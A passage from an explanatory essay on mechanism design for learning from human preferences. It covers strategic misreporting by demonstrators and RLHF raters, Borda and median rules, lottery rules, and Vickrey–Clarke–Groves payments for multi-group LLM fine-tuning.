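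Some voting rules are safe in practice because working out a profitable lie takes too much computation. The later paper shows that this defence fails here, because a computer can find the best false trajectory in polynomial time. The liar needs to know what the others will demonstrate, but a rough idea may be enough. Ben, for example, only has to know that Ana likes the office colder than he does.

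### Demonstrations that people have to live with

The same two papers show that people demonstrate honestly when the demonstrations themselves matter enough to them. The later one calls such arrangements collegial. Let w be the weight on the demonstration when deployment has a weight of 1, so that α = w/(1 + w). Suppose the task has one step and every reward is a whole number between 0 and M. A false demonstration then loses at least w and gains at most M in deployment, so if w is greater than M, honesty is best whatever rule the robot uses. With M = 10, this requires α above 10/11. The paper states the bound for tasks of any length, but over T steps the robot's behaviour can be worth up to TM, so the argument then requires w to exceed TM.

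In the grid, the strategic person became honest when the paper's version of w exceeded 100, and total welfare rose significantly. The threshold of 100 depends on how the features are scaled, because the solver weighs the person's reward against a squared distance between feature totals.

The later paper's example of demonstrations without consequences is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters trained it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts harm whoever writes them. That seems right for pranks, but someone with a stake in what a chatbot says might accept some embarrassment to influence it.

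### Voting by demonstration

A repeated choice among a few options gives a bound that is easier to use. Suppose three colleagues share a coffee machine. Each picks the blend on T mornings of their own, and the machine then picks one blend for a final shared morning. It counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote and serves the blend with the most votes.

To change your vote, you have to drink something other than your favourite on at least half of your mornings. If your favourite is better than every other blend by at least ε, this loses at least εT/2. If no blend is worth more than C, a false vote can gain at most C on the shared morning. Lying therefore can't pay when εT/2 > C, or

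T > 2C/ε

With C = 1 and ε = 0.2, the machine has to watch each person for more than 10 mornings. The rule is then straightforward, even though it is not a dictatorship and allows more than two outcomes. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because α is no longer small.

The condition is demanding, since those 10 mornings of demonstration protect only one shared morning against false votes. If the machine kept serving the winning blend for 100 mornings, a false vote could gain up to 100, and each person would have to demonstrate for more than 1,000 mornings. With these numbers, the demonstration phase always has to be more than ten times as long as the deployment phase. The result therefore offers no protection against false votes when a robot learns from a short demonstration and then works for years.

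Shorter demonstrations still deter some lies. Suppose one person values three blends at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and of the two other people, one votes for the 0.4 blend and one for the 0 blend. If she votes honestly, the blends tie and the machine picks one at random, so she expects (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.33. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. She therefore gains 0.07 by lying if she only has to announce a vote. If she has to drink a blend once to vote for it, she loses 0.2 by drinking her second choice instead of her favorite. This is more than she gains by lying, so she votes honestly.

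*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* asks how many preferences leave room for a profitable lie in this three-person, three-option vote. Write u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃ for a person's values, which add up to 1. Lying can pay only in the situation just described, where it gains u₂ − 1/3 and loses w(u₁ − u₂) in the demonstration. The preferences for which the gain is larger make up a share of

1 / [3(1 + 2w)]

of all possible preferences. That is 1/3 when people only announce their votes and 1/9 when one demonstration counts as much as the outcome. The paper gives 1/9 as the share that demonstrating removes, but 1/9 is the share that remains, and demonstrating removes 2/9. The later paper has the correct figures of 1/3 and 1/9. Even at w = 10, about 1.6% of preferences still allow a profitable lie, because some people are almost indifferent between their two favourites.

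### Honest demonstrations may not be enough

A robot that knows everyone's favourite option may still choose badly for the group. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but honest people never demonstrate it because it is neither's favourite. Seeing the favourite is enough when there is only one demonstrator, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several, the robot's loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if everyone is honest and never makes a mistake.

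One proposed procedure gets people to reveal their full ranking. People take turns choosing an option, and the robot carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Each person therefore works down their list from the top. An option scores 1 for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on. After each round, the robot has a small chance of stopping and picking an option at random. About half the time it gets through all the rounds, and it then picks an option with probability proportional to the option's score.

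With M options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times this procedure's average total. Fickinger and colleagues call that worst-case ratio the distortion, and the bound on it is the procedure's main advantage. In the two-person example, the procedure picks the middle option about 30% of the time and achieves an average total of 0.66, compared with 0.6 for a vote by favourites.

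Its final lottery gives people no reason to lie about their ranking, whatever the value of α and even if demonstrating earns them nothing. Picking an option in proportion to its score is the same as picking a person at random and then picking from their list, with the second choice half as likely as the first and the third a third as likely. Your list matters only if the lottery picks you, and then you want your real favourite at the top. This is one of the lotteries that Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows.

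### When people compare answers instead of acting

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers and say which one is better, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The Boltzmann rule with two options usually gives the likelihood of each choice. The reward model thus infers a reward from behaviour, as in IRL, but here the behaviour is only a rater's report of which answer is better.

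A rater typically earns the same whichever answer they pick and doesn't have to use it afterwards, so α is 0. The results that relied on consequential demonstrations then offer no protection, because a rater loses no more by giving a thousand false comparisons than by giving one. Gibbard's theorems apply in full, and raters can exaggerate to the end of the scale, as Ana and Ben did. The median rule and the lottery over people still work, since neither requires lying to harm the liar. Some comparisons do have consequences for the rater. For example, a programmer who picks one of two suggestions and keeps it in their own code has a reason to pick the better one. A developer worried about strategic raters could give more weight to such choices, though they represent only the people who use the product.

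In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell analyze reward models trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another answer. Borda count is an old voting rule, and voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under it.

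Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two other raters rank them B, A, C. The two who prefer B can claim that A is the worst answer. The other three can respond by claiming that B is the worst.

| Borda count | Everyone honest | Two raters put A last | The other three also put B last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

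The first lie makes B win. The lie told in response puts A back on top, but the reward model now scores C above B, although all five raters prefer B to C. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favor C, which nobody likes, over B, which everyone finds acceptable.

Pooled comparisons can also mislead when everyone answers honestly. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot stops mentioning it. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 and 20% better off by 10. Including it is worth 1.2 per user on average, but four out of five users prefer answers without it. A low-income student can't show in a comparison how much the information matters,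 and so has a strong reason to misreport other comparisons to raise its ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

One proposal is for reward models to estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. A developer who sees a wide range can tell that the comparisons depend on context the model doesn't see. The developer can't tell whether raters really disagree or are exaggerating, because both produce the same conflicting comparisons.

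### What honesty costs the group

Kleine Buening and colleagues keep each rater's comparisons separate. They assume that a rater's choices become less consistent as two answers get closer in value, so the learner can infer both what each rater prefers and how strongly. The learner then picks the policy with the highest total reward across raters. In their simplest example, one rater cares only about a first feature and another only about a second. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). If both raters are honest, the totals are 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the learner picks a and the first rater gets a reward of 1/2. If the first rater claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the learner picks b, giving the first rater 3/4 and the second nothing.

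A single liar can do far more damage. Suppose nine raters each put a weight of 1/9 on a feature that answer a has almost in full. A tenth rater would gain 0.01 from answer b and nothing from a. Answer b also scores almost 1 on a feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth rater claims to give that feature a weight of 1, b can narrowly win, and the total reward drops from almost 1 to 0.01. This lie works only because one rater can claim a preference as strong as the other nine raters' combined, so a limit on claimed strength would stop it. That limit wouldn't stop the lie in the two-rater example, where b still wins if the first rater reports weights of (0.6, −0.8), which are no stronger overall than the honest (1, 0).

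A strategyproof rule, under which honesty is always a best strategy, prevents such lies. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without limits on preferences, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best total in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. Their proof turns voters into raters and applies Gibbard's results. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer but share a second choice that they like almost as much. The shared answer has a total of almost 10, while a dictatorship picks one person's favourite, which has a total of about 1.

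The printed proof for rules that use chance is too narrow, because it covers only mixtures of dictatorships and rules with two outcomes. The 1978 theorem also allows rules in which one person chooses among lotteries. Suppose the learner picks a rater at random, then takes that rater's first choice with probability 2/3 and their second with probability 1/3. Nobody gains by lying, and in this example the learner picks the shared answer a third of the time, for an average total of about 4. This lottery still does no better than 1/k in other cases, such as when only one of the ten raters cares much about the outcome and the learner usually picks a different rater.

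### A median for reward models

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and return to the median. Their method estimates each rater's weights along with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature separately and picks the policy with the best worst case over all the medians that the margins of error allow.

They assume that the learner can set every feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it's negative. This amounts to a majority vote between two outcomes for each feature, which is one of the few cases where Gibbard's theorems don't rule out honest voting. Real answers often don't meet this assumption. A chatbot can't keep making an answer both more thorough and shorter, and once features trade off, a rater may gain by conceding one feature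 to get their way on another.

Honesty is only approximately a rater's best strategy, because errors in the estimates can flip the sign of a median. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons also have to cover the whole range of possible policies, since a lie might lead the learner to any of them. Ordinary guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset only require good coverage of the best policy.

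The shortfall from the best total is of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for coverage. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 raters to 100 requires each of them to make 100 times as many comparisons just to keep the second term the same.

The first term also relies on the median getting close to the average as more raters join. This happens if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight on the information is 1.2 and the median is −1, however many users take part. The median rule would therefore also leave out the information, even with honest raters.

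### Charging for influence

Payments avoid the 1/k limit because anyone who would gain from a lie must also pay for its effect on others. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues consider groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city, that share one fine-tuned language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider then fine-tunes the model to maximise the sum of the groups' values minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

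Without payments, they find that a group can gain by lying in most circumstances. If it places some value on every answer but doesn't value them all equally, it can gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least. To prevent this, they adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory. Each group pays the difference between the value the other groups could have had without it and the value they get with it.

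The two raters in the earlier example show how this works if we ignore the penalty term. Without the first rater, the learner would pick a, which is worth 1/2 to the second. If the first rater is honest, the learner still picks a, so the first rater pays nothing and keeps 1/2. If the first rater lies to get b, the second gets nothing, so the first pays 1/2 and keeps 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Even when both raters are honest, the second owes 1/4, because without the second rater the learner would have picked b and the first would have had 3/4 instead of 1/2.

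Sun and colleagues prove that under this rule each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other groups report, and that no honest group is worse off than it would be with no model and no payment. A group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying if the provider misreads its values by at most ε per answer, so a group of five can gain at most 0.1 when ε is 0.01.

They tested the rule with Llama-2 7B on two tasks. In the first, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. In the second, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. A group could lie by inflating its size or by exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. Both lies got the group a model it valued more, but its payment rose by more than the gain, so honesty was best in every case. The experiment covers only those two kinds of lie and a fixed set of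 blended models, so the general guarantee comes from the proof.

Calculating the exact payments requires one extra training run for each group, to estimate how well off the other groups would have been without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two versions that need less computation. One uses intermediate models saved during the main run, but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. The other stops the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative payments, meaning the provider pays some groups.

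A provider can charge hospitals, but raters expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes impractical for many real applications. The scheme also needs everyone's values in a common unit. If that unit is money, a rich group's preferences will count for more than a poor group's.

### Training the rule itself

Researchers also train neural networks to serve as the rule. The network takes people's reports and outputs a decision and sometimes payments, and training penalises the largest gain anyone could get by lying. This approach comes from auction design. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews it and describes RLHF as a voting rule that developers often use without intending to.

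Computing the penalty requires a search for the most profitable lie. The search can stop at a less profitable one, which makes the network look safer than it is. An and Du report that networks which seem to reward honesty during training can fail when a stronger search looks for lies, or when their users differ from the people in the training data. Some designs build honesty into the network's structure, but they can represent fewer rules and may not fit every problem. A developer who trains a rule this way should therefore test it with a stronger search than the one used in training, and on groups whose preferences differ from those in the training data.
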